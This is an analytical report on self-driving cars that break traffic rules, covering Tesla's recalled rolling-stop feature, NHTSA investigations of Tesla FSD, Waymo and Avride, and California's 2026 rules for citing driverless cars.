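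5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all the conditions held, the car went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph; otherwise, it came to a complete stop. For example, a car with a clear view of an empty all-way stop where two 25 mph streets meet would slow to 5 mph and roll through. It would stop if a pedestrian were waiting at the kerb or if one of the streets had a 35 mph limit.

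Most of the conditions limit the harm a mistake could do. At an all-way stop, crossing drivers have to stop too, so a driver the car has failed to detect should be moving slowly. The 30 mph limit helps if that driver ignores the sign. The visibility condition is needed because the car can't detect people hidden behind an obstacle such as a hedge.

The list also has gaps. Tesla didn't define "relevant" or "sufficient" in the filing. The condition on other cars covers only moving ones, so read literally, it allowed the car to roll out in front of a driver who had already stopped and whose turn it was, though other parts of the software may have prevented this. Tesla also didn't explain what the car would do if a cyclist appeared after it started to roll.

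Drivers chose between three profiles, described in Nedelea (2022), *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*. The descriptions of Average and Assertive included a warning that the car "may perform rolling stops", but didn't include the conditions for them. A driver who picked Average for its medium following distance also got rolling stops.

### From release to recall

Tesla released the feature to a small group of test drivers on 20 October 2020. Some accounts date the release a year later. The Next Web (2022) wrote in early 2022 that it had happened "last October", and Senators Blumenthal and Markey linked it to an October 2021 update in a letter to Musk, published by Blumenthal's office (2022). That update introduced the three profiles, which probably explains the confusion. Tesla's instructions to its service centres, *Update Vehicle Firmware To Remove Rolling Stop Functionality From Full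 Self-Driving (Beta)* (2022), are consistent with the filing, because they list affected software starting with the October 2020 version.

Streetsblog California's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) reports that road safety campaigners hardly noticed the profiles until The Verge wrote about them on 9 January 2022. Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the feature the next day and again on 19 January. Streetsblog California wrote on 13 January that a recall was unlikely any time soon, but Tesla decided to issue one a week later and filed the notice on 27 January.

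The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature. It planned to switch the feature off with an over-the-air update from early February, so owners didn't have to take their cars in.

### A violation that no safety rule required

The rolling stop was a programmed exception, since the software stopped applying a traffic rule under written conditions. A rulebook can show what the exception implies about priorities. Compare an empty all-way stop with the earlier case of a car that is going too fast to stop for an obstacle:

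| Situation | What the car does | Collision | Traffic rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty all-way stop | Stops fully | No | Kept | A second or two |
| Empty all-way stop | Rolls through | No | Broken | None |
| Obstacle too close to stop for | Stays in its lane | Yes | Kept | Does not matter |
| Obstacle too close to stop for | Crosses the solid line | No | Broken | Does not matter |

The collision rule determines what the car does about the obstacle, but at the empty intersection, stopping fully and rolling through satisfy that rule equally well. The car then rolls through only if avoiding delay or discomfort ranks above making a full stop.

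A designer could disguise that choice by changing how the stop rule measures violations instead of where it ranks. If the rule ignored any speed below 5.6 mph, a rolling stop would count as full compliance, and the car would roll even if the rule ranked near the top. The law allows no such tolerance, so the designer would only have moved the exception into the definition of stopping.

A rolling stop and a full stop tie on collisions only if the planner ignores that a rolling car has slightly less time to react. Tesla's conditions on visibility, speed limits and other road users in effect defined when that extra risk was small enough to ignore.

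The feature also saved little time. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², rolling through a stop sign saves about 1.25 seconds at 5.6 mph and less than half a second at 2 mph, plus however long the car would have stood still.

Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop don't support the possible defense that the feature kept cars from being hit from behind by drivers who don't expect a full stop. Tesla didn't require a car to be close behind, and a moving car there might have counted as "relevant" and cancelled the rolling stop.

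The senators asked Tesla why it had programmed rolling stops and who had approved them. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla's Rohan Patel replied on 4 March that Autopilot and FSD help customers drive more safely than the average American. This claim is about the systems as a whole, and it could be true even if rolling stops made them slightly less safe. A Tesla supporter posting as Whole Mars Catalog said more directly that the car rolled "to maximize comfort" and did so "by design". Musk replied approvingly and didn't dispute either point. This explanation fits the conditions better than a safety purpose does, though it isn't an official account of Tesla's reasons.

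### Why it counted as a defect

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, knew of no state that allowed drivers to roll through stop signs, according to CBS News' *Tesla Recall*. But stop signs are a matter of state law. Phil Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog California that NHTSA couldn't enforce state laws itself but could call a design unsafe for breaking many of them.

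NHTSA's power comes from a federal law on vehicle defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. Its guidance on automated driving treats this as two questions (NHTSA, 2016).

One question in a recall is whether the vehicle has a defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts faults in design and software as well as broken parts. It often has to infer a defect from how many times a part has failed, but if it knows the cause of the hazard, it considers the vehicle defective even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The cause of the rolling stops was known because Tesla had programmed them.

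The other question is whether the defect is likely to cause more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is serious enough, a very small number is enough. NHTSA bases this on a 1977 court ruling about carburettors that could set engines on fire.

The recall documents cite crash risk, and neither mentions state traffic law. Tesla wrote that entering an all-way stop without stopping "may increase the risk of collision". NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), likewise gives the consequence as a higher risk of a crash. The agency also referred to safety rather than legality when it told reporters that the federal ban covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe", so a manufacturer can't defend a dangerous feature by showing that it worked as intended.

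Neither NHTSA nor a court ruled on whether programming a traffic violation is a defect in itself. Tesla acted before NHTSA ordered anything. Its page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as issued "proactively", which is generous, since Tesla made the decision the day after a second meeting with the regulator. *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Wansley, 2024) describes the agency as relying on close monitoring and a credible threat of recalls to make developers put safety first. When a developer removes a feature in response to that threat, the legal question remains unresolved.

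There are good arguments for treating every programmed violation as a defect, since other road users rely on the traffic code and a regulator could act on a broken rule without waiting for crashes or estimating their number. But under that standard, a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child would also be defective, even though it is safer than one that doesn't. The same software would be defective in one state and acceptable in another wherever their traffic laws differ. The standard also has little support in the federal law, which is about risk.

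It would be better for the regulator to presume that any traffic violation a car is designed to commit poses an unreasonable risk, unless a safety rule requires the violation or the manufacturer shows that the risk is reasonable. Tesla would then have had to produce evidence that rolling stops were as safe as full ones.

### Was there a safety issue?

Musk responded to the recall by writing that "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view and there were no cars or pedestrians. The software allowed rolling stops at up to 5.6 mph, a speed at which a car has nearly eight times as much kinetic energy as at 2 mph, though Musk may have been describing a typical rolling stop.

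Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars for Forbes, made a fuller case against the recall in a post on his blog, *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022). He argued that a rolling stop at a deserted intersection is safe and that a car going at that speed can stop in 1.1 feet.

That distance is correct for very hard braking on a dry road, at about 9.4 m/s², if the brakes act immediately. A half-second delay adds 1.25 m. If the driver has to brake instead of the car, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds brings the total to about 4.1 m, roughly the length of a small car.

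Koopman was worried about that kind of failure. In an Associated Press report that CBS News republished, he said that all-way stops often protect children at intersections with no crossing guard, and that the software might classify a child crossing the street as not "relevant". Templeton answered that a total failure of the car's perception would be dangerous anywhere, not only at stop signs. He has a point, since a car that stops fully and still doesn't recognise the child may then drive off and hit them. A full stop helps only if the child comes into view, the software corrects itself or the driver notices during the extra second or two that the feature removed.

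The crash rate from rolling stops may have been close to zero, but the record before the recall was too short to show it. There were no known crashes, but only about 2,000 cars had FSD Beta in the third quarter of 2021, and most of the others joined in the last few months before the recall. The filing doesn't include a count of rolling stops, but if each car made two a day, the total before the recall would be about 8 million. By a standard statistical rule, no crashes in 8 million rolling stops is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 8 million. At two a day, the 53,822 recalled cars would have made about 39 million rolling stops a year, which at that rate means up to 15 crashes a year.

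Templeton also pointed to countries that mostly use yield signs and roundabouts and have better safety records than the United States. This is evidence that drivers can safely slow down instead of stopping at junctions designed for it, where everyone expects it, but pedestrians at an American all-way stop have been taught to expect cars to stop.

His comparison with cruise control is harder to answer. NHTSA has never recalled a car for having cruise control that can be set to 100 mph, and most cars will drive through a stop sign unless the driver brakes. But a driver who sets cruise control to 100 mph chooses that speed and can see it on the dashboard, whereas a Tesla driver picked a profile once and the software then determined at each intersection whether the car would stop.

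Musk and Templeton were probably right that each rolling stop carried very little risk, but Tesla could not have known that there were "no safety issues." The feature saved passengers a second or so, while the people most at risk were outside the car and gained nothing from it, so NHTSA had good reason to object.

### The recall of February 2023

A year later, NHTSA again objected to how FSD Beta handled stop signs, along with three other behaviours. On 25 January 2023 it asked Tesla for a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February and filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) on 15 February. The recall covered 362,758 vehicles.

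This time Tesla mentioned the law in its description of the defect, writing that the system could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". NHTSA went further, saying its tests had found an unreasonable risk to safety based on "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws", as Krisher (2023) reports in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*. That comes close to treating a breach of traffic law as enough to justify a recall, but the agency still presented the recall as a response to the safety risk that the violations created.

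Again there was no ruling. Tesla said in the filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "out of an abundance of caution", although it told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed. NHTSA said Tesla had launched the recall "as required by law", according to Udayavani. Musk objected to the word "recall" for a software update. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

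The two filings differ most in what they reveal about intent. In 2022, Tesla gave the cause of the defect as a function designed to skip the stop, and listed its conditions. In 2023 it entered "NR", for "not reported". The best remaining evidence is what Tesla changed, according to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*:

| Behaviour in the 2023 filing | Change in the update |
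|---|---|
| Driving through some intersections late in a yellow light | Weighs the braking needed to stop against the time and distance needed to clear the intersection |
| Standing still too briefly at some stop signs | Slows down in a way that people can perceive more easily |
| Adjusting speed poorly where the limit changes | Responds earlier to signs, and lets drivers set an excess over the limit only as a percentage |
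| Leaving a turn-only lane to go straight on | Treats the manoeuvre as a lane change and signals |

The change for yellow lights seems to correct a poor judgement. Nothing in it suggests that Tesla had wanted the cars to enter intersections so late.

The cars' behavior at stop signs is harder to interpret. Tesla described the problem as the "perceived duration" of the car's standstill, which implies that the car did stop, but so briefly that people might miss it. NHTSA described it as a failure to stop completely. If NHTSA was right, the cars were still rolling after Tesla had promised to remove the programmed exception, and the cause must have been something else, such as the way the software controlled the brakes. A smoother slowdown could address either problem. The filing therefore contains no evidence that the incomplete stops were deliberate, but it doesn't rule that out.

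Tesla seems to have regarded leaving a turn-only lane as acceptable, because the update kept the manoeuvre and added a turn signal.

The speeding was partly deliberate, since Tesla had given drivers a setting that let them tell the car to exceed the limit. The update removed the option to exceed it by a fixed number of mph, a change that matters most on slow roads. In a 25 mph zone, an extra 10 mph takes a car to 35 mph, whereas an extra 15 per cent takes it to about 29 mph. But Tesla kept the percentage setting, and the new visual warning appeared only when the set speed was more than 50 per cent above the limit.

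## Federal defect investigations of cars that break traffic rules

Tesla's rolling stops were easy to explain because the company had specified when its cars should make them. Since 2025, NHTSA has investigated Teslas that drove through red lights and Waymos that drove past stopped school buses. Neither company says it intended this behavior.

A self-driving car may break a traffic rule for several reasons. The company may have designed it to do so. The software may have put another aim ahead of the rule against the company's intent, which is an error of priority. Or the car may have failed to perceive a light, a sign or a row of cones. The remedy depends on the reason. A car that drives between cones needs better recognition if it failed to perceive them, but a change in its design or priorities if it recognised them.

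### From a complaint to a recall query

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation learns of possible defects from owners' complaints, news stories and the crash reports that companies must file. The public can also petition for an investigation, and the agency grants or denies each petition.

NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether a safety defect may exist. If it finds enough to suggest that the problem is real and significant, it moves to an engineering analysis, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. The number of reports doesn't determine which step NHTSA takes. In November 2026, it opened a preliminary evaluation of a child-seat clip after receiving five reports, and it opened an engineering analysis after receiving 701 complaints about Honda engines that failed to restart.

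A manufacturer that decides on a recall files a report describing the defect, how the company discovered it, and the remedy. It can do this at any stage of an investigation, or without one. The report is the best public source on why a car broke a rule, but it is the company's own account. NHTSA acknowledges the report with a letter that asks the manufacturer to check the details against its own records but makes no independent finding about the cause.

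If problems continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy works or whether the recall covered enough vehicles. A few reports can be enough to prompt one. In October 2026, the agency opened one after five Ford owners complained that their rear-view cameras still froze after a software update, though Ford had also reported other failures to the agency.

### Tesla: red lights and opposing lanes

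NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 on 7 October 2025. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD (Supervised) or FSD Beta, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most of the reports describe one of these behaviours:

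| Reported behaviour | Owners' complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, not stopping fully, or misreading the light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints describe more than one of these, so the rows overlap.

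FSD is driver assistance, so the person at the wheel is responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA is therefore focusing on whether the car acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no real chance to supervise it. Some of the cars reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove off while it was still red. If a car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car has moved only about 2 m when the driver brakes. If the driver has relaxed because the car was stopped, and takes 4 seconds to react, the car is 16 m into the intersection.

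Most of the evidence on red-light violations suggests perception errors. Some owners said the car's screen showed the wrong signal, and several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A confusing signal or map error could explain repeated violations at one intersection, while a car that ranked progress above stopping at red lights would probably run them in many places. This is an inference, and it doesn't apply to the cars that crossed a double yellow line while going straight.

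Tesla's update after the February 2023 recall still let cars go straight from turn-only lanes, which suggests that the design permitted it at the time. A learned network has since taken over much of the driving, and it may do the same thing for a different reason.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA, which by then had 62 complaints, sent Tesla eleven detailed requests in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). NHTSA did not ask outright whether Tesla designed or trained the software to commit violations, but full answers would do much to show whether it did.

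For every crash, Tesla has to give a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must state what signals and markings the car perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether they conflicted with its map, and what the car planned to do. For a car that drove through a red light, those entries would narrow down the cause:

| What the car perceived | What it planned | Likely explanation |
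|---|---|---|
| Green light | To go | Failure to perceive |
| Red light | To stop | Fault in carrying out the plan |
| Red light | To go | Error of priority, or deliberate violation |

To decide between the explanations in the last row, an investigator would need to know what Tesla wanted the car to do. NHTSA also requested a description of the system's design and capabilities, Tesla's tests, the reason for each relevant software change, and an account of how consistently the system obeys traffic laws. This information could show whether engineers treated such runs as failures.

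The table may be too simple for a learned driving network. The part of the software that identifies the light for the screen may be separate from the part that decides to move. A log entry for a red light would then show that some part of the software had identified the light, but not that this information reached the part that made the decision.

Another request bears more directly on intent, because it requires Tesla to list every alert that drivers receive when the system "takes an action that may violate a traffic safety law". An alert designed for such violations would be good evidence that Tesla had foreseen them and let them happen. The absence of one would prove less, since Tesla might not have expected the car to break the law.

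The letter lists four kinds of violation: those involving red lights, opposing lanes, lane use and railroad crossings. It does not list speeding, although a speed profile that lets the car exceed the limit is a clearer case of deliberate violation than any of the four. NHTSA may consider other violations if it receives evidence of them.

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer NHTSA, and the law allows penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. A company can ask NHTSA to treat its answers as confidential, so the public may never see the most useful parts. Land Line found 55 documents on the public page for the agency's separate investigation of how FSD performs in poor visibility, and nearly all were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

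The two FSD investigations are easy to confuse because each covers about 3 million cars. NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The other, PE25012, does not appear as an upgrade among the ten newest cases that NHTSA listed on 19 November, which go back to 23 October.

The cause is clearer in the visibility cases. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. Sun glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras, and the software didn't detect the problem until just before the crash, if at all. Tesla released an update, but analysis found that it would have affected only three of the nine incidents. No ranking of traffic rules would have prevented these incidents, because they were failures of perception.

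### Waymo and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. After a news report of a Waymo passing one in Atlanta, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, on 17 October 2025. The agency wanted to know "how the system is designed to comply with school bus traffic safety laws", according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

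The school district in Austin, Texas, then listed 19 incidents of its own and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* recounts that in one incident, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Tanya Topka, who directs the Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the district's request, had a software fix, or planned a recall.

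Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its cars try not to impede "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting behind or opposite a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The cars had already been trying not to impede buses, but this problem began only with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how they predicted what other road users would do.

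So two errors had to coincide, a wrong prediction and a wrong priority. If the car correctly predicts that the bus will stay where it is, waiting breaks neither rule. If it wrongly predicts that the bus is trying to leave, it has to break one of them:

| Prediction | What the car does | Impedes the bus | Passes a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus will stay | Waits | No | No |
| Bus will stay | Drives on | No | Yes |
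| Bus wants to leave | Waits | Yes | No |
| Bus wants to leave | Drives on | No | Yes |

In the upper two rows, waiting is the better choice whichever rule ranks higher. In the lower two, the ranking decides, and the cars drove on. The priority may have been wrong for years without causing a violation, because the two rules seldom conflicted until the predictions changed. (Waymo did not say whether its software ranks rules explicitly or whether the priority comes from weights or training.)

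Engineers who test a rule hierarchy mainly on ordinary driving can miss rules ranked in the wrong order, because the order has no effect until rules conflict. An update to another part of the software can create such a conflict. Testers would have to feed the planner wrong predictions on purpose to find out how it responds.

Waymo's remedy changes the order of priority so that its cars no longer rank keeping out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is better than correcting only the prediction, because a car that misjudges the bus again will now wait. The case is harder when the waiting car is blocking an ambulance. A ranking without exceptions would keep the car in place, even though the delay might put a patient at greater risk than creeping aside would put the children.

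When its cars illegally passed school buses, Waymo treated the violations as faults and corrected them, so they were not deliberate. Monitoring detected the earliest known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo kept its cars in service for the few weeks between finding the cause and getting the corrected software to the last car on 17 November. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

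### Most of the incidents came after the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether Waymo's recall update had worked. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified in the original investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update.

Independent evidence indicates that the problem continued. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is looking into a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. Another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route two days later.

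The later incidents may have different causes from the earlier ones. In at least one, a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, misidentified a school bus, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Cars can also fail to recognise a bus or its stop arm, or detect the arm too late to stop. Ranking the school-bus rule highest doesn't prevent any of these failures, because the rule applies only once the car or its assistant has recognised the bus.

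NHTSA has said it wants to identify the causes of the later incidents as well as judge the remedy. If the cars are still driving on to get out of the way of buses, the remedy failed. If they are failing to recognise the buses, the remedy may have worked as Waymo said it would, and the cars have a second defect that the recall never covered. Children crossing the road are in the same danger in both cases, but the two defects need different repairs.

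Wilson reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean there have been no violations. The earliest case in Waymo's recall report led to no citation, and the company found it by monitoring its cars.

### Between the cones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed through freeway construction zones. In the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 2 July, Waymo attributed this to the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", not recognising the construction zone, or both.

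The incidents fall into two groups. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo wrote that they "did not recognize" the signs, so these were perception failures. Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way on 18 May. Waymo gave both explanations for these incidents, joined by "and/or", and didn't say which applied to which car.

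An ordering error could have sent a car into a closed lane if its planner ranked avoiding other traffic above keeping out of closed lanes. When traffic in the open lane is merging and braking hard and the lane behind the cones is almost empty, such a planner would choose the closed lane, however slight the danger from that traffic. A planner that considers only the vehicles it can see will often rate a closed lane as the safest part of the freeway, because the cones keep vehicles out. The lane's dangers are harder to see, such as a stretch of missing road surface or a worker about to step out from behind a lorry.

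A passenger's account is consistent with this but can't confirm it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place" when his Waymo sped up past construction signs and lights. The car may have sped up to get away from the traffic, or it may have failed to recognize the construction zone and accelerated because the lane was open.

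Waymo's remedy deals with both possibilities. The updated cars recognise construction zones better, give them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Slowing down is probably the most useful change when detection is uncertain, because it doesn't depend on perfect recognition. Waymo also arranged for its remote staff to help more when a car does enter a zone. A version of the report that Waymo submitted on 17 June had described the remedy only as software to keep the cars out of construction zones and detect when they were in one, and had not mentioned a change of priorities.

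If the two rules were simply swapped, so that keeping out of closed lanes always outranked avoiding traffic, a car about to hit a stopped lorry would have to stay in its lane even if the space behind the cones was visibly empty. It would make more sense to split the hazard rule, ranking imminent collisions above lane closures and lesser hazards, such as a car merging too close, below them. Waymo's wording, "more appropriately prioritize", is compatible with either a split or a swap. Neither would have helped the six cars in Phoenix, because entering a closure that the car doesn't recognise doesn't count as a violation.

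### Closed lanes again, and a police officer out of sight

Waymo had installed the remedy in all its driverless cars by 29 June, but on 19 November it filed two more recalls. One of them, 26E086, again concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents showing that it covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and that there were eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California had already barred Waymo's cars from freeways in the state, and because Waymo had no software remedy yet, it took them off freeways nationwide.

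Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the June remedy. The new incidents don't establish whether the cars failed to recognize the closures, gave too low a priority to avoiding them, or failed for a new reason. Waymo described the circumstances only as "unusual", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

California police sometimes create a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass. One Waymo tried to pass anyway and briefly used the shoulder, until the police blocked that too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that he was confused the first time he met such a roadblock as a driver, but stayed behind it. A video would not show whether the Waymo failed to understand the command and treated the patrol car as a slow,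 erratic vehicle to overtake, or recognised a police operation and still put progress first.

The other recall, 26E087, covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes from the filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* seems to describe the same collision, in Austin, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

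The car recognised the officer, interpreted the signal correctly and obeyed it, but apparently did not keep obeying once the officer was out of sight. Neither a wrong priority nor a simple failure to perceive describes this case well. An order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it. *TrafficSignBench* gave its planner a memory of speed-limit signs because a speed limit likewise still applies after the sign is out of view.

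Software that stores an officer's signal also needs a rule for when to discard it. With a 5-second limit, a passing bus can block the car's view long enough for the command to be lost, but with no limit the car will keep waiting at the intersection after the officer has left. A sensible design might keep the car stopped while its view is blocked, look for the officer again when the view clears, and contact a remote assistant if nobody is there. Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, but it hasn't published how the new software determines when a command has ended.

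### Avride and the school-zone petition

In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, after sixteen crashes there and in Austin. The cars had merged into other vehicles, failed to slow down behind them, and hit stationary objects. NHTSA wrote that the crashes "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" and may also involve traffic violations, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

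Being too assertive is a different fault from driving incompetently. A developer can adjust how small a gap the car will accept, but a car that hits a stationary object usually has a more serious problem. A small gap may also be safe only for a car that predicts other drivers well, so a developer who makes a car more assertive needs to show that its predictions are good enough. A person was monitoring the car in all sixteen crashes and didn't prevent them.

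In October 2026, NHTSA was also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. If the claim is true, the cars could be designed to keep up with traffic, or they could be failing to recognize that a lower limit applies at certain hours. A petition is only a request for an investigation, so it provides little evidence for the claim or for either explanation.

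### What the counts leave out

Fifty-eight incidents in 2,882,566 Teslas is about one for every 50,000 cars. This isn't a rate of violations, because the total includes every car equipped with FSD, whether its owner uses it daily or never. If those cars had driven 1 billion miles with FSD engaged, there would have been one reported incident per 17 million miles, or one per 86 million if they had driven 5 billion. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the number of miles driven each month with and without FSD engaged.

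Knowing the mileage would not be enough to calculate the true violation rate, because most people who experience a minor violation don't report it to the government. Crashes can also be under-reported. In the visibility investigation, Tesla described limits in how it labelled its data, and NHTSA believes these may have led the company to under-report crashes during part of the period. A comparison with human drivers would be even less reliable, because people don't file complaints with NHTSA when an ordinary driver runs a red light.

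Counts are also a poor guide to whether a remedy worked. Waymo's earliest known school-bus case came 56 days before it finished the update, and NHTSA opened the recall query 354 days after. If there were 20 incidents in the earlier period, the same daily rate would produce about 126 in the later one. An update that prevented 80 per cent of those would still leave about 25, a majority of the total of 45. School holidays would reduce the later number, and fleet growth would increase it. NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is compatible with a remedy that prevented most of the violations.

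The absence of collisions also needs careful interpretation. If the 12 citations were the only school-bus incidents, a true collision rate of up to about one in five incidents would still have had at least a 5 per cent chance of producing no collisions. Waymo probably knows of more incidents, which would make its record more reassuring, but its recall report doesn't give the number.

Investigators can learn a good deal from a few incidents, even without mileage data. One well-documented incident proves that a car can break a rule in a particular way, and investigators may find the cause in the car's logs. Several incidents at one intersection suggest a fault that investigators can reproduce. A run of incidents soon after a software release points to something in that release, which is roughly how the school-bus problem appeared.

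The number of times a car could have committed a violation is the most useful figure for judging how common the violation is. A Waymo driving at night or in July can cover thousands of miles without encountering a school bus that is letting children off. Twelve citations would mean a serious failure rate if Waymo's cars had encountered 500 stopped school buses in those weeks, but a low one if they had encountered 50,000. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for miles, days and trips, but not for the number of red lights the cars encountered.

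## Who answers for a violation when no one is driving

NHTSA looks for defects that affect a whole fleet, but a police officer usually sees one car commit one violation. If a person is driving, the officer tickets them. Until July 2026, an officer in California who saw a driverless car run a red light could do little except tell the company.

### Why a ticket had no addressee

In California, a ticket for a moving violation goes to a licensed driver and counts against that driver's licence. A driverless car has no such person, as Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). For this reason, police in San Bruno didn't write a ticket when they stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025. They notified Waymo so that it could correct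 the software, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026).

In 2024, the state legislature passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, but it could not take effect until the DMV wrote regulations. The DMV announced the regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer.

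The notice applies only while an automated driving system is engaged. The state's definition excludes driver assistance, so a ticket for a Tesla on FSD (Supervised) still goes to the person at the wheel. The definition also covers Level 3 systems, even though someone is sitting in the driver's seat. The section of the Vehicle Code that creates the notice doesn't specify whether police could also ticket that person.

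### What the officer writes and where it goes

The officer who issues the notice must have observed the alleged violation. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the notice must identify the violation, its date, time and place, and the car's number plate, and confirm that the automated system was engaged. The officer leaves the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene.

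An officer who saw the car behave in a way that might have injured someone can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the company's deadline:

| What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company sends the notice to the DMV | 72 hours after receiving it |
| The company sends a notice marked for priority review | 24 hours after receiving it |
| If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV | 72 hours after the incident |

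Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), the 72 hours start when the officer issues the notice, but the DMV can set a different period.

The regulation doesn't require an officer who stops a self-driving car to send the DMV a copy of the noncompliance notice, so the department may depend on the company to report its own car. A company that misses the reporting deadline risks losing its permit, according to the DMV's memo to manufacturers, the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

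A resident's video of a car running a red light isn't enough for a notice, because no officer saw it happen. The DMV can still ask the company to explain the incident, because the regulations let the agency demand information after a credible report from the public or a post on a public website.

### No fine, but a permit to lose

The notice carries no fine under either the statute or the regulation on notices, though newspapers often call it a ticket. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary, and determines "what remediation, if any, is required", as Groveman put it in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. If the company can't correct the problem, or its cars keep breaking the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

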